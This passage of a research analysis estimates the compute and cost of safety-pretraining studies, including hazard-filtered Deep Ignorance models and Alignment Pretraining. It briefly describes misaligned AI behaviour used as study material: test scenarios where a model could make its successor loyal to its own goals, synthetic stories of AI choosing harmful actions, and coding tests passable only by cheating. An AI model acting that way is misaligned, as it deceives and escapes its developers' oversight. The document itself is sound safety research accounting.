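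### How many runs the papers needed

The 2025 paper's results draw on eight pretrained models. Five were trained on successive versions of the corpus, from the ordinary one to the one with all the data changes. The other three were trained with warning tokens at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and the 5% rate worked best. The test of tags in instruction tuning needed no new pretraining because it could start from the ordinary base model. The paper doesn't give the length of each ablation run, so 600 billion tokens for each of the eight is an assumption.

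The follow-up has seven models: three starting points, each with and without warning tokens, and the safe-only model. The five training runs noted in one chart appear to be repeats of the small classifier that reads the activations. The other error bars come from repeated sampling, so they don't measure variation between pretraining runs either.

The second study could have cost much less than seven full runs. Every model with a delayed start begins on safe text, so the team could have copied the safe-only model at 20% and 60% and continued from there. Each copy would then need only the remaining 80% or 40% of a run:

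1 safe-only + (2 × 1) + (2 × 0.8) + (2 × 0.4) = 5.4 runs

Three of the seven also match models from the 2025 paper: the safe-only model and the two with interventions from the start. Reusing those would leave only 2.4 runs' worth of new training. Sam and colleagues don't mention either saving, and they say each variant took six to seven days, which suggests they trained each one separately.

| Pretraining (totals estimated here from the reported cost of one run) | Equivalent full runs | H100-hours | Cost |
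|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 8 | 36,900–43,000 | $111,000–$129,000 |
| 2026 paper, separate runs | 7 | 32,300–37,600 | $97,000–$113,000 |
| 2026 paper, with shared early training | 5.4 | 24,900–29,000 | $75,000–$87,000 |
| 2026 paper, also reusing three earlier models | 2.4 | 11,100–12,900 | $33,000–$39,000 |

Pretraining for the two papers probably cost between $144,000 and $242,000 in total, excluding failed or exploratory runs. Comparing only the ordinary corpus with the full set of data changes would take two runs and cost about $28,000 to $32,000.

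Branching from a safe-only checkpoint at 60% would be cheaper still, with each new intervention costing $5,500 to $6,500 to test. But starting at 60% worked less well than starting at 20% after the mathematics finetuning, where the benefits of safety pretraining were clearest.

### Rewriting 100 billion tokens

Making the data also took a lot of compute. For an 8-billion-parameter model to write 100 billion tokens takes

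2 × 8 billion × 100 billion = 1.6 × 10^21 operations

If the original documents are about as long as the new versions, reading them takes as much arithmetic as writing the new versions. The total is 26% to 52% of the arithmetic in one training run, or 1,100 to 2,200 H100-hours by the standard estimate.

That estimate is optimistic for writing. During training, a chip can process all the tokens of a passage at once because the whole text already exists. When a model writes, it has to produce tokens one at a time, and the chip must fetch all the model's parameters from memory at each step. Software can generate hundreds of documents together so that they share each fetch, but writing is usually still slower than estimated.

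At an assumed 10,000 tokens per second on each H100, the job takes 2,800 H100-hours and costs $8,300. Speeds between 5,000 and 20,000 tokens per second give a range of 1,400 to 5,600 H100-hours, or about a quarter of a training run to slightly more than a whole one. The refusals and moral lessons add to the cost, but the paper doesn't give their sizes. The paper also mentions a synthetic dataset of 300 billion tokens in one place, which would triple the cost, but its abstract and dataset description both give about 100 billion.

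Maini and colleagues wrote their first rewriting prompts for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, but settled on the 8-billion-parameter version for its balance of speed and quality. Producing the whole dataset with the larger model would have taken nearly nine times as much compute.

### Scoring text with a 7-billion-parameter model

The team used two scorers and gave each document the higher of the two scores. One was Qwen 2.5-7B, a general language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which received a rubric of about 500 words with each document. The other was a classifier with 137 million parameters. If Qwen read all 600 billion tokens, the scoring took

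2 × 7 billion × 600 billion = 8.4 × 10^21 operations

Reading the documents with Qwen takes more compute than a training run, which takes 6.12 × 10^21 operations. By the standard estimate, the reading takes 5,800 H100-hours and costs $17,500, excluding the compute Qwen needs to write a score and a reason for each document.

Maini and colleagues don't state how much text each scorer read, and their descriptions suggest different answers. They write that Qwen scored their pretraining data, and taking the higher of two scores requires both scorers to read every document. But the abstract describes filtering 600 billion tokens with a classifier trained on 10,000 labelled examples, which sounds like the small scorer. They also mention 600,000 scored samples that they used to refine their thresholds. If Qwen read only those, at perhaps 1,000 tokens each, it needed about 6 H100-hours, or $17.

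The method as described fits a large scoring job better than a small one, but Qwen probably scored fewer than 600 billion tokens. This is because the training corpus includes code, mathematics and the rewritten text, and the team may not have scored all of that with both models.

Results on held-out web pages suggest that much smaller scorers could have done most of the scoring. Recall is the share of documents rated unsafe by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that the scorer also flagged. Recall depends on whether "unsafe" starts at a score of 1 or 3.

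| Scorer | Parameters | Recall, score 1 or higher (reported) | Recall, score 3 or higher (reported) | H100-hours to read 600B tokens (standard estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-base (used) | 137M | 77% | 68% | 110 |
| gte-large | 434M | 89% | 66% | 360 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 560M | 92% | 52% | 470 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B (used) | 7B | 89% | 52% | 5,800 |
| gte-base and Qwen together | 7.1B | 95% | 75% | 5,900 |

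The classifier with 434 million parameters matches Qwen at the lower threshold and clearly beats it at the higher one, with about a sixteenth of the compute. Adding Qwen to the smallest classifier does improve results, but the team doesn't report combining two small classifiers, which might have done as well. All these figures are calculated with GPT-4o-mini's ratings as the correct answers, so they could favour scorers that make the same mistakes as GPT-4o-mini.

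Small classifiers run less efficiently than the table assumes. At the rate of the FineWeb classifier from the previous section, scoring 600 billion tokens would take 240 H100-hours, about twice the estimate for the smallest scorer here, but would still cost only $720.

A bigger scorer can also make odd mistakes. Llama 3.1, which the team tried before choosing Qwen, gave a score of 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. Another way to save compute is to have the large model read only the documents that a lightweight filter flags as suspicious, as the Deep Ignorance team did with a blocklist. This works only if the filter misses very little.

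Maini and colleagues have published the rewritten text, the refusals, the moral lessons and a safety classifier, so a group repeating their experiment doesn't need to produce them again. Their project page lists the training code as forthcoming.

New kinds of intervention need new data. *Beyond Safe Data* (ICML 2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on web text with short comments on its safety inserted at regular intervals. Scoring 600 billion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model and rewriting 100 billion with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 8,600 H100-hours, or $26,000, nearly as much as the two training runs needed for a comparison.

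## Deep Ignorance: models trained on hazard-filtered data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) changed pretraining data to limit what models know, whereas Korbak's group and the Carnegie Mellon group changed it to make models behave better. The team came from the research non-profit EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They removed text related to biological threats from a large web corpus and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining (called annealing in the paper) on a mixture with more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions. For models trained on filtered data, the team repeated some of the data to reach the same number of tokens.

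The method is meant for models whose parameters anyone can download. Developers can't monitor how people use such a model, and users can train away its refusals. Teaching the model knowledge it never acquired should be harder.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous work. On two versions of the test that make guessing harder, the unfiltered model averaged 39.7% and the most strictly filtered model averaged 29.9%. Random guessing would score 25%. The two models' averages on general benchmarks were nearly equal, at 56.1% and 55.5%. Further training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text raised the filtered models' scores but left them below the unfiltered model, whereas safeguards added after pretraining failed much sooner. Filtering gave little protection when the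 information was in the prompt, as it might be for a model with a search tool.

This kind of study needs a control model that knows enough for filtering to make a measurable difference. Deep Ignorance trained its unfiltered model until it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, only slightly above the 46% scored by always choosing the longest answer. Even so, a model the size of SafeLM might not have been large enough, since SafeLM scored close to chance on MMLU, while the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 45%. Studies of toxicity or refusals can use much smaller models because those behaviours don't depend on detailed knowledge.

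### What one run costs

O'Brien and colleagues calculate the compute for one run as

8.32 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion = 3.14 × 10^22 operations

The usual rule, 6PD, would give 2.26 × 10^22. Most of the difference comes from activation checkpointing.

In the forward pass, each layer of the model turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations, which the backward pass uses to compute the gradients. A training program normally keeps all the activations in the GPU's memory until the backward pass has used them. With activation checkpointing, it keeps only the input to each layer and discards everything computed inside the layer. When the backward pass reaches that layer, the program recomputes the discarded values from the saved input, uses them, and discards them again.

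The memory saving is large. The reported batch, divided among 128 chips, comes to 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens per chip. By the formulas in EleutherAI's *Transformer Math*, a guide to training costs, storing all the activations would take about 146 gigabytes per chip, even with an attention routine that avoids storing the largest tables. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes, and the parameters and gradients take up at least 28 of them. Storing only the layer inputs takes 8.6 gigabytes. (The paper's settings list 32 sequences per chip, which would double both activation figures.)

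The price is one extra forward pass, or about 2 operations per parameter per token, which raises the constant from 6 to about 8. The rest can be worked out from a short program that one of the co-authors published earlier (Anthony (2023), in *Transformer FLOPs with Dense/MoE*). With the model's dimensions and the program's default vocabulary size, the constant breaks down as follows:

- the usual rule: 6.00
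- second forward pass: + 2.03
- attention between tokens, which 6PD leaves out: + 0.47
- input embedding table, which needs no multiplication: − 0.18
- total: 8.32

O'Brien and colleagues describe 8.32 as an empirical finding, but the exact match suggests that it came from this formula or one like it. The formula slightly overcounts attention, because it assumes that every token draws on the whole sequence and not just on the tokens before it. Correcting that would bring the constant down to about 8.0. (The paper also gives the backward pass as 2PD, which must be a slip, since only 4PD makes the total 6PD.)

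Each chip averaged 558 trillion operations per second, so a run took 15,632 H100-hours, or about five days on 128 chips. That costs $46,900 at the reference price. The operation count overcounts attention, but the hours are still right if the team's software used the same formula to measure speed, because the errors cancel out.

The reported utilisation of 56% counts the repeated forward pass as useful work. If we count only 6PD, as for the other studies, each chip ran at 402 trillion operations per second, or 41% of its peak. The standard estimate for this run is 15,720 H100-hours, within 1% of the reported figure. The estimates for the smaller runs in the earlier sections were all less accurate.

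Larger matrices keep the chips busier. The team also trained with GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's own library, so they had more experience with their tools than most academic groups. Another possible reason is 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 can perform at up to twice its 16-bit speed. The paper gives the training precision as 16-bit but also lists settings for an 8-bit mode, and it is unclear whether the team used it.

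A run of this size might be cheaper without activation checkpointing. If each chip processed four sequences at a time and added up the gradients over four rounds, the activations would take about 37 gigabytes, which might just fit in memory. Skipping the second forward pass that checkpointing requires would remove about a quarter of the arithmetic and save up to 3,800 H100-hours, or $11,400 per run. The real saving would probably be smaller, because chips work less efficiently on small batches, but a few minutes of training would be enough to measure it.

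### How the filter works

The filter has two stages, a keyword blocklist and a small classifier.

To make the blocklist, the team used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to extract specialist terms from 15,231 papers on hazard-related biology. They dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. The blocklist flagged any document with at least two of these terms, which came to 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. In tests on labelled documents, it caught 98% of the hazard-related ones, but about half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

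The classifier then checks only the flagged documents. It is ModernBERT-Large, an encoder (a model that analyses text but doesn't write it) with about 395 million parameters, finetuned on 198,184 examples. The filter splits long documents into chunks and removes a document if the classifier estimates that any chunk has more than a 1.05% probability of being hazardous. Even with such a low threshold, the filter kept nearly half of the flagged midtraining documents.

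O'Brien and colleagues give this budget for applying both stages to all the data:

| Step | Operations (reported) | Share of the filter's budget (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling web documents with Llama 3.3 | 4.45 × 10^19 | 17% |
| Writing extra training examples with Llama 3.3 | 1.33 × 10^20 | 51% |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10^18 | 2% |
| Running the classifier on flagged pretraining documents | 6.92 × 10^19 | 27% |
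| Running the classifier on flagged midtraining documents | 7.77 × 10^18 | 3% |
| Total | 2.62 × 10^20 | 100% |

The total is 0.83% of the operations in one training run. (The rows add up to 2.61 × 10^20, which presumably differs from the stated total because of rounding.) More than two-thirds of the total was used to prepare examples for the classifier, and 30% to run it.

The largest item in the filter's compute budget may be too high. The budget lists the 70-billion-parameter Llama as the model that wrote the extra examples, but the paper's description of the data names an 8-billion-parameter version. Spread over about 90,000 examples, the reported operations come to about 10,600 tokens per example for the larger model, which is reasonable for reading a scientific paper and rewriting it. The smaller model would have had to process more than 90,000 tokens per example, which is too many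 for that task. The team probably calculated the compute as if the larger model had written the examples. If the smaller one wrote them, the whole filter took about 0.45% of the compute of a training run.

The classifier's operation count also gives a rough estimate of how much text the blocklist flagged. At 2 operations per parameter per token, the classifier processed about 88 billion tokens of the pretraining data. The flagged documents were 8.4% of the total but contained nearly 18% of the text, so they were about twice as long as average, as expected, since a long document has more chances to contain two blocked terms. Filtering with the blocklist alone therefore probably removed more than a sixth of the text.

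The small classifier saves more compute than the blocklist does. Without a blocklist, the classifier would have had to process all 550 billion tokens, raising the filter's total compute to about 2% of a training run's. Processing 600 billion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model, as Maini's group may have done, takes more than 100 times as many operations as both classifier passes here.

### Few operations but many hours

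The filter looks much more expensive in hours. The filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s:

1.5 × 24 × 80 = 2,880 H100-hours, or $8,600

This is 18% of the GPU-hours in a training run. It probably doesn't include preparing the classifier's examples, since EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the project, says the main filtering run used no large language models. The run's GPU arithmetic was therefore only the two classifier passes, which took 7.7 × 10^19 operations, or 0.25% of the operations in a training run. At the speed the GPUs reached in training, this would take 38 GPU-hours. The actual speed was about 7 trillion operations per second per GPU, less than 1% of the peak.

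O'Brien and colleagues don't explain the difference. The following explanations are inferences from their description:

- **Keyword search.** Ordinary processors search for the blocked terms. If the search ran on the same machines as the classifier, the GPUs sat idle during it but still counted towards the hours. There were 499 million documents to check against 6,178 terms.
- **Slow arithmetic.** The team trained the classifier in full 32-bit precision. If they also ran it that way, each chip's peak was only about 67 trillion operations per second, and the classifier would have needed around 1,000 hours at 30% utilisation.
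- **Moving data.** The machines had to load, tokenize and save hundreds of billions of tokens. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, includes data loading and tokenization among the steps that take time without adding many operations.
- **Uneven documents.** Some chunks are much shorter than others, so some of the computation goes on padding. Chips that finish their share early may also have to wait for the rest.

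The keyword search is probably the easiest of these to fix. A team could run it on cheap machines without GPUs and rent H100s only for the flagged documents. Scoring those would take about 40 H100-hours at the FineWeb classifier's speed, or perhaps 150 because this classifier is larger. That would cut the GPU cost from $8,600 to about $450.

One filtering run can also be used for many models. Once the classifier has scored the documents, changing the threshold requires no new scoring, and a filter that uses only the blocklist doesn't need the classifier. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the GPUs the team used to develop the filters, so at least part of this work cost the team nothing.

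### Eighteen models from four pretraining runs

The team released 18 models, listed on EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* page. Four are checkpoints from the end of the 500-billion-token stage, one trained on unfiltered data and three on data filtered in different ways. Another eight continue from those checkpoints through midtraining. The remaining six are copies of midtrained models with added safeguards, which take little compute to add.

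The training therefore covered about 2.4 trillion tokens:

(4 × 500 billion) + (8 × 50 billion) = 2.4 trillion

At 15,632 H100-hours per 550 billion tokens, this comes to 68,200 H100-hours, or $205,000. In the table below, the biology score is the average of the scores on the two WMDP-Bio versions. A lower score indicates less biology knowledge. The loose filter uses both stages but removes a document only if the classifier's estimate is above 50%.

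| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Biology score (reported) | General score (reported) | New training, H100-hours (estimated here) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% | 15,632 |
| Loose | Loose | 33.7% | 55.8% | 15,632 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% | 15,632 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist only | 31.0% | 56.2% | 1,421 |
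| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 29.9% | 55.5% | 15,632 |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist and classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% | 1,421 |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only, with false biology text added (two models) | not listed | not listed | 2,842 |
| Total | | | | 68,212 |

O'Brien and colleagues trained the two models with false biology text to test whether teaching a model wrong information would protect it better than filtering alone. They found no convincing evidence that it did. They describe mixing this text into midtraining, but EleutherAI lists this step as finetuning. If it was a short finetuning stage, the suite needed about 2,800 fewer hours.

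The eight midtrained models needed only four pretraining runs because some of them share a checkpoint. Two start from a checkpoint pretrained on data filtered with both stages, and four start from one pretrained on data filtered with only the blocklist. Training all eight from scratch would have taken 125,100 H100-hours and cost $375,000. Sharing checkpoints saved 56,800 of those hours (45%), or $171,000.

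The branched runs cost only $4,300 each, but they can be used only to study midtraining. The four combinations of the stricter filters scored within 1.1 points of one another on biology, which is too close to rank them with one run of each. The unfiltered model already scored 37.2% before midtraining, so most of its biology knowledge came from the first 500 billion tokens. A team that wants to remove this knowledge by filtering has to pay for a new pretraining run.

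The loose filter, which needed its own pretraining run, gives a more informative comparison. It removed only 0.9% of pretraining documents and 2.0% of midtraining documents, yet it lowered the biology score about 60% as much as the strictest filter did. A more accurate classifier might get most of the benefit while removing very little text.

The differences in general score are less meaningful. The best filtered model beats the unfiltered one by 1.8 points, but nearly all of this gap comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score fell from 63% to 47% during midtraining, so the score seems to depend heavily on the midtraining data.

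EleutherAI has published 101 checkpoints from each pretraining run, so other researchers can also test a new midtraining idea without repeating pretraining, for about $4,300 plus the cost of a control. The published midtrained models could serve as controls if the researchers copy the original recipe closely. A later study of text about AI behaviour reused the unfiltered model.

### The $476,000 contract

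O'Brien and colleagues report that they did all the pretraining under a compute contract worth $476,000. The ICLR version of the paper (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. The contract's value is 2.3 times the $205,000 estimated for the released models.

A higher price per hour could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The released models alone would have used up the contract only if each H100-hour cost $6.98. That is slightly more than Amazon's on-demand rate in October 2026, and a customer who commits to 128 chips for weeks normally pays much less. Lambda charged $2.99 in 2025.

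At $3, the contract would buy 158,700 H100-hours, enough to run 128 chips for nearly 52 days. The released models needed about 22 days of uninterrupted training. The paper doesn't account for the other 30, but it gives some clues:

- **Interruptions.** The 15,632 hours per run are calculated from the average speed during training, so they leave out crashes and restarts. The acknowledgements thank Prime Intellect, a compute provider, for help with hardware problems on the cluster during pretraining.
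- **Idle time.** A team that rents a whole cluster pays for it between runs too, while people check results and prepare the next dataset.
- **Unreleased runs.** The team had to find out how long to train before the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, and they designed the midtraining mixture to raise its score. Both probably took some trial runs. Large sweeps of the training settings are unlikely, because the authors say they did almost no tuning.
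- **Unused hours.** The figure is the total value of the contract, and the team may not have used all of it.

If unreleased or failed training accounted for the whole gap, it would have used 90,500 H100-hours, enough for nearly six full runs. That seems like a lot for a team that did so little tuning, so idle time and a higher hourly price probably explain much of the gap.

The contract also doesn't cover the whole project. The team used Isambard, a British research cluster, to test whether further training could restore the missing knowledge. Each test apparently took 17 hours on two H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Four tests on each of the 11 models examined most closely would add about 1,500 H200-hours, roughly a tenth of a pretraining run.

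## Pretraining on text about AI behaviour: 20,000 GPU-hours per model

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested self-fulfilling misalignment, the idea that a model trained on text about AI behaving badly might predict that AI assistants behave badly, and so behave badly itself when acting as one. Web text contains a lot of writing about AI, from the plots of films about murderous robots to research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. The study trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on corpora that differed mainly in their text about AI, and used the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model as the control.

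The team comes mostly from Geodesic Research, a non-profit in Cambridge, England, and includes Kyle O'Brien, the first author of the Deep Ignorance paper. The training recipe is nearly the same as before, with 550 billion tokens per model. The team trained one version of the model on the ordinary corpus. For another, they used a keyword blocklist to remove documents that mention AI companies, language models or fictional machines such as HAL 9000, along with documents that combine a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and the team repeated some of the remaining ones to fill the gap.

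The last two versions were trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, roughly 1% of the total. In these documents, which include short news articles, research papers and film plots, an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the harmful option in one set and the good option in the other, and each document explains why.

To measure the effect, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions with two possible answers each. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Claude based 2,671 of the questions on essays, podcasts and blog posts about AI safety. The synthetic documents retell the scenarios in these questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions come from a textbook and have no matching documents.

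| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | The same, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

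In the reported results, adding stories of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data cut the share of questions on which the model chose the misaligned action from 45% to 9%, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. Removing text about AI reduced the share much less.

The evidence that misaligned stories make models worse is weaker than the evidence that good stories make them better. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with added misaligned stories chose it 51% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so these two models may not have had much of a preference. The ordinary model also had the strongest tendency to pick an answer by its position, which pushes its average towards 50% because the team asked every question with the answers in both orders. Two further models that saw the misaligned stories only near the end of training provide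 better evidence. They chose the misaligned action 67% and 74% of the time, which guessing is unlikely to explain.

### What remains after post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, followed by preference training on more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Without a system prompt (the standing instruction that a developer puts before a conversation), the gap between the ordinary model and the one trained on aligned stories shrank from 36 points to 22, which is still large.

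Oddly, the model with aligned stories got slightly worse, and the model with misaligned stories ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues attribute the slight worsening to the safety examples in post-training, which cover misuse and toxic language but not AI systems that deceive people or seek power. For the second result, they suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

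That mismatch also makes alignment pretraining look more necessary than it may be. Olmo 3, an ordinary open model of about the same size, scored 15.2% on the same questions without a system prompt, close to the 13.2% for the model trained on aligned stories. So a model can reach a similar score in another way, but the comparison can't show which part of Olmo 3's training was responsible. Olmo 3 had more training of every kind, including a reinforcement learning stage that Tice and colleagues left out.

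The effect did survive further finetuning on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The models kept roughly the rates they had at the end of post-training. Finetuning weakened the effect of pretraining far more in the Carnegie Mellon study, but that study measured compliance with harmful requests, which finetuning may change more easily.

### Where the 20,000 hours come from

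Tice and colleagues report more about cost than any of the earlier groups. Each run used 256 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, averaging 449 trillion operations per second per chip. It took about 20,000 GPU-hours including post-training, or a little over three days. They estimate that each model cost $35,000, assuming a price of $1.75 per GPU-hour.

The paper's main text gives the figure in H100-hours, and the appendix gives it in GH200-hours. A GH200 combines a CPU with a GPU of the same generation and peak speed as the H100, so one GH200-hour can count as one H100-hour here.

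The usual rule gives 2.26 × 10^22 operations, the same as for Deep Ignorance. At the reported speed, that would take 14,000 GPU-hours, which is less than the total of 20,000.

The missing 6,000 hours are mostly repeated work. The team used the same software and nearly the same settings as Deep Ignorance, where activation checkpointing raised the constant to 8.32. With that constant, the parts add up as follows (estimated here):

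- 550 billion tokens of training: 19,400 hours
- 5.5 billion synthetic tokens: 200 hours
- example conversations in post-training: 140 hours
- preference training, which took 5 hours on six B200s, a newer and faster chip: the equivalent of about 70 hours
- total: 19,800 hours

Midtraining used longer sequences than pretraining, which may add nearly 500 hours for attention. Either way, 20,000 is a fair rounding.

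This is 28% more than the 15,632 hours of a Deep Ignorance run, almost entirely because the newer runs were slower. The two papers report similar utilisation despite this because they measure it against different peak speeds. Tice and colleagues' 57% is a share of 794.5 trillion operations per second, an estimate of the most an H100 can achieve in practice, while the 56% for Deep Ignorance is a share of the official peak of 989 trillion. Measured against the official peak, the newer runs reached 45%, or 33% if only the 6PD operations are counted.

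The paper doesn't explain why its runs were slower per chip. One possible reason is that the number of chips doubled while the batch stayed at 4.2 million tokens, so each chip processed half as many tokens between gradient exchanges. If so, the team finished sooner but used more GPU-hours. At Deep Ignorance's speed, each model would have taken about 3,800 fewer GPU-hours, worth $11,400 at the reference price.

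The price of $1.75 per GPU-hour is harder to justify than the number of hours. It is well below Lambda's 2025 rate, and an index reported by EconoTimes stood at $2.95 on 28 November 2026. At the reference price of $3, a model costs $60,000. The team probably paid neither price, since it had access to the public Isambard cluster.

### Four models from scratch

The team didn't train all four of the paper's main models from scratch. For the ordinary model, which serves as the control, they reused the Deep Ignorance checkpoint after 500 billion tokens and added new midtraining, saving about 17,700 GPU-hours, or $53,000. However, the control and the new models were trained on data in a different order and on different clusters, so the comparison is a little less clean than it looks.

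An appendix adds another model trained from scratch, with AI text removed and aligned stories added, which brings the number back to four. This model chose the misaligned action 4% of the time before post-training and 16% afterwards, compared with 9% and 13% for the version without filtering. The $60,000 comparison therefore suggests that filtering adds little once the aligned stories are included.

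The team also made several cheaper models by changing only the end of training. Counting those, the study comes to about $283,000:

| Part of the study (estimated here) | Number | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained from scratch, including post-training | 4 | 80,000 | $240,000 |
| Separate midtraining runs | 6 | 10,600 | $31,800 |
| Continued pretraining | 3 | 106 | $300 |
| Post-training of the other models | 7 | 1,000, plus 210 B200-hours | $5,000 |
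| Synthetic documents | 11 billion tokens | not comparable | $5,500 |
| Total | | 91,700, plus 210 B200-hours | $283,000 |

The six midtraining runs include one for the control and two that tested fiction about friendly AI companions. The B200-hours are priced at $9.52 each, from the same EconoTimes report. At the team's own rate of $1.75 per GPU-hour, the four full models alone would cost $140,000. Failed and exploratory runs would add to all of these figures.

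Writing the synthetic documents cost little in comparison. The team paid about $500 to generate the first billion tokens with GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using discounted batch services. The full set has nearly 15 million documents and about 11 billion tokens, half about aligned AI and half about misaligned AI. At the same rate, the full set would cost about $5,500.

Most of the other 10 billion tokens presumably came from the four open models the paper also lists, which have 12 to 32 billion parameters. If the largest of these wrote all of them at a guessed speed of 2,500 tokens per second per H100, the job would take 1,100 GPU-hours and cost $3,300. Two of the open models reason before they answer, and the discarded reasoning could easily double or triple both figures. Even so, the documents cost much less than one training run, and the team has published them.

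### The price of starting late

Tice and colleagues also tested whether the stories need to be included from the beginning. They trained one model with 500 million tokens of aligned stories spread through midtraining. They trained another on the same 500 million tokens after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary midtraining text, so this continued pretraining covers only 1 billion tokens.

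The paper doesn't report GPU-hours for these versions separately, but their share of the tokens gives a good estimate. Midtraining uses 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, or about 1,800 GPU-hours. Continued pretraining takes about 35 GPU-hours. The table leaves out post-training, which costs about $700 per version.

| When the model saw the aligned stories | New training, H100-hours (estimated here) | Cost (estimated here) | Base model (reported) | After post-training (reported) | The same, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless (reported) |
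|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 19,600 | $58,800 | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 1,800 | $5,300 | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Continued pretraining only | 35 | $106 | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

The estimates for the later stages are a little low, because sequences grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens at the start of midtraining. Including the extra attention computation raises the estimates to about 2,250 GPU-hours for midtraining and about 45 GPU-hours ($135) for continued pretraining.

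Continued pretraining, which costs about $100, did nearly as well as the full-length version, which costs $59,000. The 2-point difference is too small to mean much with one run of each, and on the filtered corpus continued pretraining did better, ending at 11.9% compared with 15.6% for the full-length version. Post-training costs several times as much as continued pretraining.

It is harder to say why midtraining did worse than a much shorter stage of continued pretraining with the same stories. The stories made up half of the text in continued pretraining, compared with 1% in midtraining, and came at the very end of training. Either difference could explain the very low 0.9% in the base model. But neither explains why the midtrained model lost so much more of its improvement in post-training, and Tice and colleagues say they lack clear explanations for several of these patterns.

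The low price depends on starting from a finished base model, but many are free to download. Geodesic Research has since said that it is moving away from full pretraining runs because "midtraining can do the job" and lets it work with larger models. Companies had also told the group that changes to midtraining are easier for them to adopt. Geodesic now mostly uses Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters, of which about 12 billion are active for each token. By the standard estimate, counting only active parameters, training it on another billion tokens takes 50 H100-hours, or $150. The real cost would be higher because a model this large has to be spread over many chips, but it would still be tiny compared with the cost of pretraining.

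### What the team couldn't afford

Tice and colleagues trained each model once and say that limited resources ruled out repeats. Their error bars therefore cover only variation across the eight phrasings of each question. Variation between training runs is unlikely to explain a fall from 45% to 9%, but it could explain smaller effects. Models trained with aligned stories scored 2 to 4 points lower on average on seven tests of general ability, and one of them lost 11 points on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Tice and colleagues say that the cost of pretraining made it impossible to tell how much of these drops was ordinary variation.

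A second run of each full-length model would have cost another $240,000. Repeating the cheap version, which consists of continued pretraining and post-training, would cost about $800 each time, or $8,000 for ten repeats. These repeats would miss any variation that arises in the first 550 billion tokens, but they would show whether the difference between 13% and 15% is larger than the variation between repeats.

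Another option is to use smaller models. Manifund's *Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, a funding proposal, budgets for two seeds of every pretraining run. It allots 1,700 H200-hours to two ordinary runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, or about $5,100 if an H200-hour costs the same as an H100-hour. The standard estimate for both runs is 1,420 hours, so the budget looks realistic.

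The budget also shaped the evaluations, in which models chose between two written options. That is very different from acting in the world, but more realistic tests need a model that can use tools and carry out long tasks, which these models can't. The team trained several weak models to compare more kinds of data, when the same budget might have paid for one or two stronger models. That was probably the right choice for a first study, but it leaves open whether a model that picks the good option on a written test would also behave well when it acts.

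### Does the effect reach realistic behaviour?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested this on a much more capable model, the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, one version of the model trained on 340 million tokens of the published aligned stories, another on the same amount of the misaligned stories, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, code and question answering. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the stories.

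On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions. On seven tests of chat behaviour, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations, the models trained on aligned and misaligned stories mostly scored similarly. Both did at least as well as the model trained without stories, and on one test the model trained on misaligned stories did better. On tests where the model acts as an agent, such as coding tasks that it can pass only by cheating, the three models' averages did not differ significantly.

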